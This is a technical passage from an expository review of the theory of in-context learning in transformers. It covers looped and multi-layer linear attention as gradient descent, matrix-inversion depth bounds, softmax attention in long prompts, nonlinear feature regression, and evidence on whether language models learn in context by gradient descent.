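A *looped* transformer applies the same layer several times, so all steps share one matrix. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) uses this simplification to prove the first global result for more than two layers. With task covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ and long enough prompts, every global minimum has zero cross terms and a matrix close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. The paper also proves that, for isotropic inputs, gradient flow gets close to such a minimum.

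The proof relies on a weaker condition than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality used for one layer, because the loss is very flat near its minimum. With $L$ loops, it behaves there like the $2L$-th power of the distance to the minimum. The proof therefore guarantees only that the loss falls as a power of training time, about $1/t^2$ for two loops, instead of exponentially, and only down to a level set by the prompt length.

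The theorem that locates the minimum requires extremely long prompts, about 650 million examples for 10 features and two loops. In the paper's experiments, the learned matrix was close to the identity for isotropic inputs even when prompts had fewer examples than features. One layer looped $L$ times did about as well as $L$ separate layers. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when they ran for more loops at test time.

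Gatmiry and colleagues also bounded the error when the covariance changes. If the prompt's covariance stays between $\zeta\Lambda$ and $(2-\zeta)\Lambda$, the squared error shrinks roughly as $(1-\zeta)^{2L}$. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, rotating the covariance by 10 degrees caused an error of 0.36 with one layer. Five layers reduce that error to below 0.001, but the steps diverge if the rotation exceeds about 28 degrees.

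Separate matrices give a model more freedom than a shared one, but the model can overfit to the covariances it trained on. Suppose one feature has variance 1 or 8 in pretraining, and prompts are long. Two layers storing 1 and 1/8 are exact at both variances, because one layer removes all the error at variance 1 and the other does so at variance 8. But at variance 4 the remaining error is $(1-4)(1-0.5) = -1.5$ times the slope, which is worse than always predicting zero. Two loops with the shared value 2/9 leave an error of 60 per cent of the slope at variances 1 and 8, and only 1 per cent at variance 4. With a shared value, the error at any variance between two others is never larger than the larger of the errors at those two.

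*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* proves that this failure can grow exponentially with depth. For some training distributions, a model with separate layers can reach zero loss and still have a large error after an exponentially small change in the distribution. Looped models avoid this if pretraining includes enough prompts with high variance in every direction. The paper also proves that if the error falls from layer to layer for every covariance, all the layers must store the same matrix. A model can stop early by checking the residuals in the examples' label slots, since small residuals guarantee an accurate prediction.

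### How many layers an inverse takes

The same paper shows that a model with restricted layers needs a number of layers proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$ to handle every covariance with condition number up to $\kappa$. Each layer multiplies the error by a factor $(I - AS)$, so after $L$ layers the error is a polynomial of degree $L$ in $S$ that equals 1 at zero. Of these polynomials, *Chebyshev polynomials* stay smallest over a given range of eigenvalues, and a model can produce them by using a different step size in each layer. A looped model has to use the same step size in every loop, so with plain gradient steps it needs a number of loops proportional to $\kappa$.

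Layers without the restriction can do better because they can multiply matrices that earlier layers have computed. The degree of the polynomial can then grow exponentially with depth, and the required number of layers is proportional to $\log\kappa$. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) constructs such a model. Two linear attention layers, each with two heads and width $4d$, replace an estimate $X$ of the inverse by

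$$2X - XSX .$$

Each step squares the error matrix $I - XS$, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. Progress is slow at first because the initial estimate is a small multiple of $S$.

The number of layers needed to reduce the worst direction's error to one per cent is approximately:

| Condition number | Shared step size | Chebyshev step sizes | Newton inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 27 | 30 |
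| 10,000 | 23,000 | 265 | 56 |

Newton inversion is no better than Chebyshev steps at a condition number of 100, but needs about a fifth as many layers at 10,000. These counts assume suitable weights, and the constructions do not show that training finds them.

*Layer normalisation*, a standard part of transformers that the linear model omits, offers another way to invert the covariance. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses it to fit a line with one feature and an intercept. The first of two layers centres the inputs and labels. The second computes the covariance between inputs and labels and the variance of the inputs, and places the variance in two entries with opposite signs. These two entries are much larger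 than the others, so normalising the token amounts to dividing by the variance. This gives the least squares slope without repeated steps.

Hagiwara also trained a model with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and found that the model mainly used this method. The training targets were the least squares predictions themselves, which may have made the method easier to find. With several features, one division would not be enough, because least squares requires a matrix inverse.

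### Writing down intermediate estimates

A layer that outputs the task vector can repeat its step on its own estimates, as described earlier. Javanmard and colleagues use this repetition only at test time. On long test prompts, each step multiplies the error in the weakest direction by

$$\frac{1}{1 + N/(1+h)}, \qquad h = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. They call $h$ the hardness of a task. Hard tasks involve directions that contribute little to the total variance, so the stored matrix shrinks them strongly.

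More steps can compensate for shorter pretraining prompts. For $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4,1)$, where $h$ is 5, a layer pretrained on prompts of 20 examples takes four steps to estimate the second weight to within one per cent, while a layer pretrained on prompts of five examples takes eight.

More steps can also make the answer worse if pretraining covered a direction too little. The layer pretrained on 20 examples stored 0.769 for the second feature, so its steps diverge when that feature's test-time variance exceeds 2.6. At a variance of 3, the error is 1.3 times the correct weight after one step and 2.9 times after four. Javanmard and colleagues compare this to overthinking in language models. They recommend pretraining on a diverse mix of tasks, including hard ones relevant to the test, and report experiments with linear attention and GPT-2 models that support this.

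Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, train a model on the successive estimates that gradient descent would produce. The model learns to predict the next estimate and, at the end, the true task vector $w$. For isotropic inputs, they prove that gradient flow learns the repeated step. The resulting model recovers $w$ almost exactly from a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Without intermediate estimates, the best layer takes a single gradient step and still has a substantial error.

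In that work the model imitates gradient descent. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, add a second stage of training, in which the model generates its own estimates and every one of them is compared with the true task vector. The model then learns something close to the *heavy-ball method*, which adds momentum to gradient descent:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha_t(Sv_t - b) + \beta_t(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

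The momentum term requires both the current and previous estimates, which are available because the chain of thought keeps every estimate in the prompt. With ten examples per feature, gradient descent with the best fixed step size eventually multiplies the error in the worst direction by about 0.57 per step, while heavy-ball momentum multiplies it by about 0.32.

Cai and Cao prove that the trained model's estimates follow the heavy-ball method one step behind. The proof assumes special starting weights, keeps one block of weights fixed and allows very few steps, with the number growing only as $(\log d)^{1/4}$. The theorem requires, up to a constant, over a trillion features to keep the squared gap between the model's estimates and heavy-ball's to at most 10 per cent of heavy-ball's squared error. The requirement is mild for a gap of 50 per cent, which is still small enough to show the faster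 convergence.

### A covariance that depends on the task

In all these regression models, the task vector is drawn independently of the rotation or scale of the inputs, or from a prior tied to their covariance. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, study prompts in which one hidden vector determines both the covariance and the task. Each example has a hidden number $u$, such as the content that an image and its caption share. The inputs are $um$ plus noise of variance 1, and the label is $\zeta u$. The vector $m$ and the number $\zeta$ change from prompt to prompt. The input covariance is then $I + mm^\top$, and the best weights are

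$$w = \frac{\zeta}{1 + \lVert m\rVert^2}\, m .$$

For long prompts, $b$ approaches $\zeta m$. A single layer would therefore have to divide by $1 + \lVert m\rVert^2$, but no fixed $A$ can do this for every prompt, because the divisor is 2 when $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 1$ and 4 when $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 3$. Barnfield and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed weights, the probability that the prediction converges to the optimal one as the prompt grows is zero. Their result also covers cross terms and softmax attention with any finite number of heads. If $\lVert m\rVert$ were the same in every prompt, one linear layer would be enough, even with $m$ pointing in random directions, because $w$ always lies along $m$ and only one eigenvalue matters.

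Their solution is a deep model that gradually builds transformed inputs $F$ from the originals $X$:

$$F \;\leftarrow\; F + \alpha\,(X - SF).$$

The term $SF$ comes from *cross-attention*, which takes its queries from $F$ and its keys and values from $X$. Each layer also adds the original inputs again. Starting from zero, $F$ approaches $S^{-1}X$, and a final linear attention layer averages these transformed inputs, weighted by the labels, to give $S^{-1}b$, the least squares solution. After any number of layers, this simple version makes the same prediction as an equal number of plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$, so its advantage over a single layer comes from depth.

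Barnfield and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds a suitable $\alpha$. As depth grows, it approaches

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{2 + m_{\text{low}} + m_{\text{high}}},$$

where $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ are the smallest and largest values of $\lVert m\rVert^2$. This is the same rule that gave 0.5 for variances of 1 and 3. If $\lVert m\rVert^2$ ranges from 1 to 3, then $\alpha = 1/3$ and each layer leaves at most a third of the error, so five layers leave at most 0.4 per cent. The optimality theorem takes the prompt length to infinity first and then the depth. For finite prompts, a separate bound adds an error of order $d/M$.

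They also tested a version with softmax attention and the other standard parts of a transformer. On a noisy task of recognising digits from images and sound, it was 63.9 per cent accurate, compared with 62.7 per cent for a standard cross-attention transformer with more parameters. In predicting the velocities of simulated galaxies from their positions, it explained 30 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent for least squares.

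## Softmax attention, nonlinear features and language models

Most of the theory so far assumes attention without softmax, labels that depend linearly on the inputs, and pretraining on regression prompts alone, none of which holds for language models. Adding softmax changes the results less than dropping either of the other two assumptions, provided that prompts are long and the inputs are Gaussian.

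### Softmax attention over long prompts

A softmax layer averages the labels with positive weights and multiplies the average by the value weight $\alpha$. The weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{u^\top x_i}$, where $u = Kx_{\text{query}}$. For Gaussian inputs and linear labels, the average approaches a simple limit as the prompt grows:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[y\,e^{u^\top x}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{u^\top x}\right]} = w^\top \Lambda u .$$

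Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{u^\top x}$ and rescaling it gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $\Lambda u$. The limiting softmax prediction is then $\alpha w^\top\Lambda K x_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top A\Lambda w$, with $A = \alpha K^\top$ as before. Linear attention has the same limit, since $b$ approaches $\Lambda w$. Boursier and Boyer (2026) use this shared limit to extend results on linear attention to softmax attention in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*.

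A softmax average stays within the range of the prompt's labels. This doesn't matter in the limit, because an infinite Gaussian prompt contains labels of every size, but it reduces accuracy in a finite prompt. With $A = \Lambda^{-1}$ and $\alpha = 1$, the weights have to shift the average input to the query. For a typical query with 20 features, so few examples lie in that direction that the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of about one in 500 million of the prompt's $M$ examples, or $Me^{-20}$.

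A larger $\alpha$ with a smaller $K$ makes the weights more even, but it also magnifies the random error in the average label. For long prompts, the best compromise is $\alpha^2 \approx d$. At that value, with 20 isotropic features and noiseless labels, the softmax layer has about 2.9 times the sampling error of linear attention. A second head of opposite sign can remove most of the excess error by cancelling the magnified average. This is consistent with the two-head models that von Oswald and colleagues trained.

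Boursier and Boyer bound the gap between softmax attention's output on a finite prompt and its infinite-prompt limit, for independent tokens with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The mean squared gap is at most of order $(\ln M)/M^{c}$, where $M$ is the prompt length and the exponent $c$ depends on the weights and the dimension and decreases as the inputs spread out. A similar bound holds for the gradients, so over any fixed training time, softmax training stays close to linear training if prompts are long enough.

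Given long enough prompts, gradient flow from the kind of initialization Zhang and colleagues used brings a softmax layer's loss as close as desired to the minimum, for any invertible feature covariance $\Lambda$. In the infinite-prompt limit, $K$ converges to a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. The theorem does not specify how long the prompts must be or prove that the weights converge at a fixed prompt length. In experiments with five isotropic features, linear attention had a lower error than softmax throughout, but the difference narrowed as prompts grew.

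In *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, Xu and Fang (2026) prove a faster rate, with a mean squared gap of order $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/M$. Their result allows dependent inputs if the dependence fades quickly enough with distance in the sequence. It mainly requires that the examples' scores against the query have variance at most 1. For $A = \Lambda^{-1}$, this means $\alpha^2$ must be at least about $d$, which is also roughly the best scale for accuracy.

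Their theorem also covers elliptical inputs, which are linear transformations of a rotationally symmetric distribution. For these inputs, the limit has an extra positive factor that depends on the query, so the prediction is no longer linear in the query. For example, if a single feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average label approaches $w\tanh(u)$ instead of $wu$. These values nearly agree at $u = 0.1$, but at $u = 2$ the softmax average is $0.96w$, less than half of the linear value. Non-Gaussian inputs therefore give nearly linear predictions only when the scores are small.

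Xu and Fang set the weights by hand so that $A$ is a multiple of the identity. A head then takes a plain gradient step, and more layers must compensate for the missing inverse covariance. With a few hundred examples, their eight-layer stack closely matched eight gradient steps of size 0.01. For features with variance 1, those eight steps recover at most 8 per cent of $w$, so the experiment confirms the limit but does not test whether the stack solves the regression.

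Xu and Fang apply the same limit to text generation. In a very long stationary text, each layer's output would come to depend only on the current token, so the model would choose each new token based only on the previous one. They suggest that this explains why language models fall into repetitive loops. They acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary. For example, a prompt that moves from instructions to examples to a question is not.

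### A window that fits the tasks

The linear limit also depends on the labels being linear. With squared labels, linear attention always predicts zero, and softmax attention does better. For a single standard Gaussian feature $x$ with label $x^2$, the softmax average approaches $1 + u^2$, which has the right shape but the wrong constant term.

In *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024), Collins, Parulekar and colleagues worked out what a softmax layer learns from nonlinear tasks. In their basic case, the inputs lie on a sphere, so they all have the same length and a higher score means that an example is closer to the query. The layer averages the labels in a window around the query. Scaling up the key-query matrix narrows the window. A narrow window avoids examples whose true labels differ from the query's, but it averages away less of the noise.

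They prove that pretraining sets the width to balance the two errors. One family of tasks consists of functions made of two linear pieces, with a slope of at most $L$ in either. The best scale for the key-query matrix then lies between

$$\left(\frac{NL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/(d+2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{NL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)},$$

up to constants. With five features, a hundred times as many examples would multiply the scale by roughly two to four. The window narrows slowly because nearby examples are rare in several dimensions.

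Linear attention can't adjust a window, because scaling $A$ multiplies every example's weight by the same factor. Collins and colleagues prove that its loss on these tasks is at least of order $L^2$, however many examples the prompt contains. This is because the layer's prediction changes sign when the query does, so it can't fit any part of the function that is the same at $x$ and $-x$. With five features, this part has a mean square of $0.37L^2$.

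However, $0.33L^2$ of that comes from a random constant added to each function. If every input included an extra feature equal to 1, linear attention could fit the constant, and its error over long prompts would fall to about $0.01L^2$. So the lower bound is mostly due to the missing intercept. Softmax has a more substantial advantage on functions that bend more, such as cosines with several periods.

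Pretraining stores the window width in the weights, as it does $A$. In experiments with five features and 200 examples, Collins and colleagues tested models on cosine functions with a maximum slope of 1. Pretraining on linear functions with the same maximum slope worked well, but pretraining on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did not. For this layer, matching the smoothness of the test functions mattered more than matching their form.

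An inverse covariance appears in this setting too. If the inputs are $x = \Sigma^{-1}s$, with $s$ uniform on the sphere, and the task vectors are stretched to match, the best key-query matrix should compare the original points $s$, which requires a multiple of $\Sigma^2$. This is proportional to the inverse covariance of $x$. The theorem has $\Sigma$ instead of $\Sigma^2$, which does not follow from its assumptions. Collins and colleagues also prove that softmax attention can learn to ignore directions that never affect the labels, as linear attention does through the task covariance.

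### Regression on features built by earlier layers

A linear layer can fit nonlinear functions if earlier layers turn each input $x$ into a vector of features $\phi(x)$. With $\Lambda_\phi = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$, the last layer can then predict

$$\hat y = \left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i\,\phi(x_i)\right)^{\!\top} \Lambda_\phi^{-1}\,\phi(x_{\text{query}}).$$

This is the earlier formula with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. For example, let $x$ be uniform between $-1$ and 1, with features $1$, $x$ and $x^2$. Then

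$$\Lambda_\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \frac13 \\ 0 & \frac13 & 0 \\ \frac13 & 0 & \frac15\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda_\phi^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \frac94 & 0 & -\frac{15}{4} \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ -\frac{15}{4} & 0 & \frac{45}{4}\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the label is $x^2$, the average of $y_i\phi(x_i)$ approaches $(\frac13, 0, \frac15)$. Multiplying this by the inverse feature covariance gives the correct coefficients, $(0, 0, 1)$, whereas a linear layer on $x$ alone cannot predict this label.

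In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that performs the whole calculation. Its early layers use attention with a ReLU, and position markers let each head select one token and multiply two of its entries. These layers compute $x^2$ from $x$, then $x^3$ and $x^4$ from $x$ and $x^2$, and so on. The highest available power doubles each time, so degree $p$ takes about $\log p$ layers. The early layers compute the features exactly, and the final linear layer stores $\Lambda_\phi^{-1}$.

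Errors then come from two sources: the target may not be exactly a polynomial, and the prompt's feature covariance $S_\phi$ differs from $\Lambda_\phi$. If the target is a polynomial with coefficients $a$, the prediction error is

$$a^\top\left(S_\phi\Lambda_\phi^{-1} - I\right)\phi(x_{\text{query}}).$$

The proof bounds $S_\phi - \Lambda_\phi$ with the *matrix Bernstein inequality*, which limits how large a sum of independent random matrices with mean zero is likely to be. If feature vectors have length at most $r$, the largest singular value of the difference is typically of order $r^2\sqrt{(\log p)/M}$. Suppose also that the coefficients have length at most $B$, the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_\phi^{-1}$ is $\nu$, and every target lies within $\epsilon$ of such a polynomial. The mean squared error is then at most of order

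$$\frac{B^2\nu^2r^6\log p}{M} + \epsilon^2\left(1+\nu^2r^4\right).$$

The rate $1/M$ is the same as for linear regression, but the factors multiplying it can be very large. For degree 4 and inputs uniform between $-1$ and 1, $\nu$ is about 305. With $B = 1$ and no constant, the first term falls below 1 only after about 16 million examples. The exact error for a polynomial target is at most $24/M$ times the mean square of the label, so 1,000 examples bring it below 2.5 per cent of that mean square. The bound is loose because it multiplies several worst cases and because powers of $x$ are nearly redundant as features. A different basis for the same polynomials would give the same predictions but a different bound.

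Hsu and colleagues build both the features and the inverse by hand. Their full theorem covers any weights in this class of transformers that minimize the loss on $T$ pretraining prompts. For a fixed degree, it adds a term of order $\sqrt{M\log(M^2T)/T}$. $T$ has to grow roughly as $M^3$ to reduce this term to $1/M$, because the construction uses more heads for longer prompts. The theorem does not show that gradient training finds these weights, or that they contain powers of $x$ and their inverse covariance.

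They also trained models on random polynomials of degree 4. The error fell roughly as $1/T$, faster than the bound requires, and scaled similarly with a fixed number of heads. A softmax transformer did about as well as one with the constructed architecture, while a purely linear transformer improved more slowly with more data. Trained models can therefore learn the task, though models with similar errors may have different weights.

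### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested, based on models trained for simple regression, that gradient descent might explain in-context learning in transformers generally. Later that year, Dai and colleagues claimed more directly that examples in a language model's prompt change its internal activity much as fine-tuning on those examples would. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model's own weights, whereas in the regression theory a layer's output matches a gradient step on a small linear model that exists only implicitly.

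Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) retested the second claim in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how the attention outputs changed when examples were added to the prompt and when the model was fine-tuned on those examples. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged only 0.10 over six text classification datasets, where 1 would mean the same direction. Untrained models, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high on four of the five datasets compared.

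The original measure rescaled the outputs before comparing them. Deutch and colleagues show that this rescaling can make two unrelated random changes look similar, with a score of 0.25, higher than the average of 0.19 for fine-tuning. On a second measure, based on changes in attention scores, the trained model did better on three of five datasets, so the evidence against a resemblance is mixed.

They also point out that each layer receives information only from earlier layers during a forward pass, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts it using gradients from later ones. When they let each layer learn only from its own prediction, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

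Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to both claims. First, regression models train directly on in-context learning, whereas language models acquire the ability from predicting ordinary text. Second, at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the key and query matrices that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand would be over 99.99 per cent zeros, while the model's actual matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. Rotating the coordinates of the tokens turns the same construction into one with almost no zeros, so the second objection is weaker than it looks.

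The order of examples is a more serious problem. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, and so does $x_{\text{query}}^\top A b$. When Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples into LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with order-sensitive methods. So a language model cannot be computing exactly this formula, although it might compute something close to it with weights that depend on position.

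Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same examples. Fine-tuning on eight examples did poorly, and it took 512 to reach accuracy comparable to that of in-context learning with only a few:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (textual inference) | 39% | 72% |
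| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (textual inference) | 36% | 65% |

Accuracy on a two-way task can fall below one half here because the correct answer had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. The ten most likely tokens also overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about whether the model performs an implicit regression internally. The fine-tuning minimised a text-prediction loss over 200 passes through the examples, whereas one linear layer takes a single step. Shen and colleagues also tried updating only the value matrix of one layer, but they could not search every part of the network that might hold an implicit model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an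 open hypothesis.

### Exact weight updates that need no learning

Later work found an exact correspondence of another kind. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that a transformer block with examples in its prompt gives the same output as a block without them but with different feed-forward weights. Let $h_0$ be the attention output for the query alone and $h$ the output with examples. If $W$ is the first feed-forward matrix, then

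$$Wh = (W + \Delta W)\,h_0, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(h-h_0)h_0^\top}{\lVert h_0\rVert^2}.$$

The update has rank one, and blocks with skip connections also need a change to a vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to architectures such as Llama and Gemma. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) generalises it further but leaves the study of these updates in language models for future work.

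The identity is true for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot explain why a trained model learns from examples and an untrained one doesn't. The update also depends on the query through $h_0$, so, as *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates* notes, it does not directly yield one set of weights that would replace the prompt for every query. In the linear regression model, by contrast, the implied weight vector $Ab$ is the same for all queries.

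*Learning without training* and the extension to Llama and Gemma both relate the updates to gradient descent. As the model reads more tokens, $\Delta W$ changes, and each change equals a gradient step on a suitable loss. But this is true of any sequence of matrices if the loss can be chosen freely, because a loss linear in $W$ can have any matrix as its gradient. Unlike the squared error in the regression theory, such a loss need not measure how well the model predicts the examples.

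Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain earlier outputs and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the outputs in proportion to their scores, by analogy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In several language models, high-scoring examples received more attention, and new outputs moved towards them. This is consistent with their theory, but also with any other method of imitating the best examples.

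### Has anyone found the inverse covariance?

No one seems to have reported finding an inverse feature covariance in a language model's weights. Even if a model used one, it would be hard to recognise, because the relevant features would be hidden activations and the regression formula predicts an exact inverse only for long prompts or special task priors. The rank of a single head is also severely limited. In LLaMA-7B, for example, each head compares vectors of length 128, while the hidden activations have length 4,096.

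Testing the model's behaviour may be easier than reading its weights. Researchers could stretch the hidden activations of both the examples and the query along one direction by the same factor. That direction's contribution to the prediction would grow with the square of the factor if a layer used a stored matrix, but would stay the same if the model computed the inverse covariance from the prompt.
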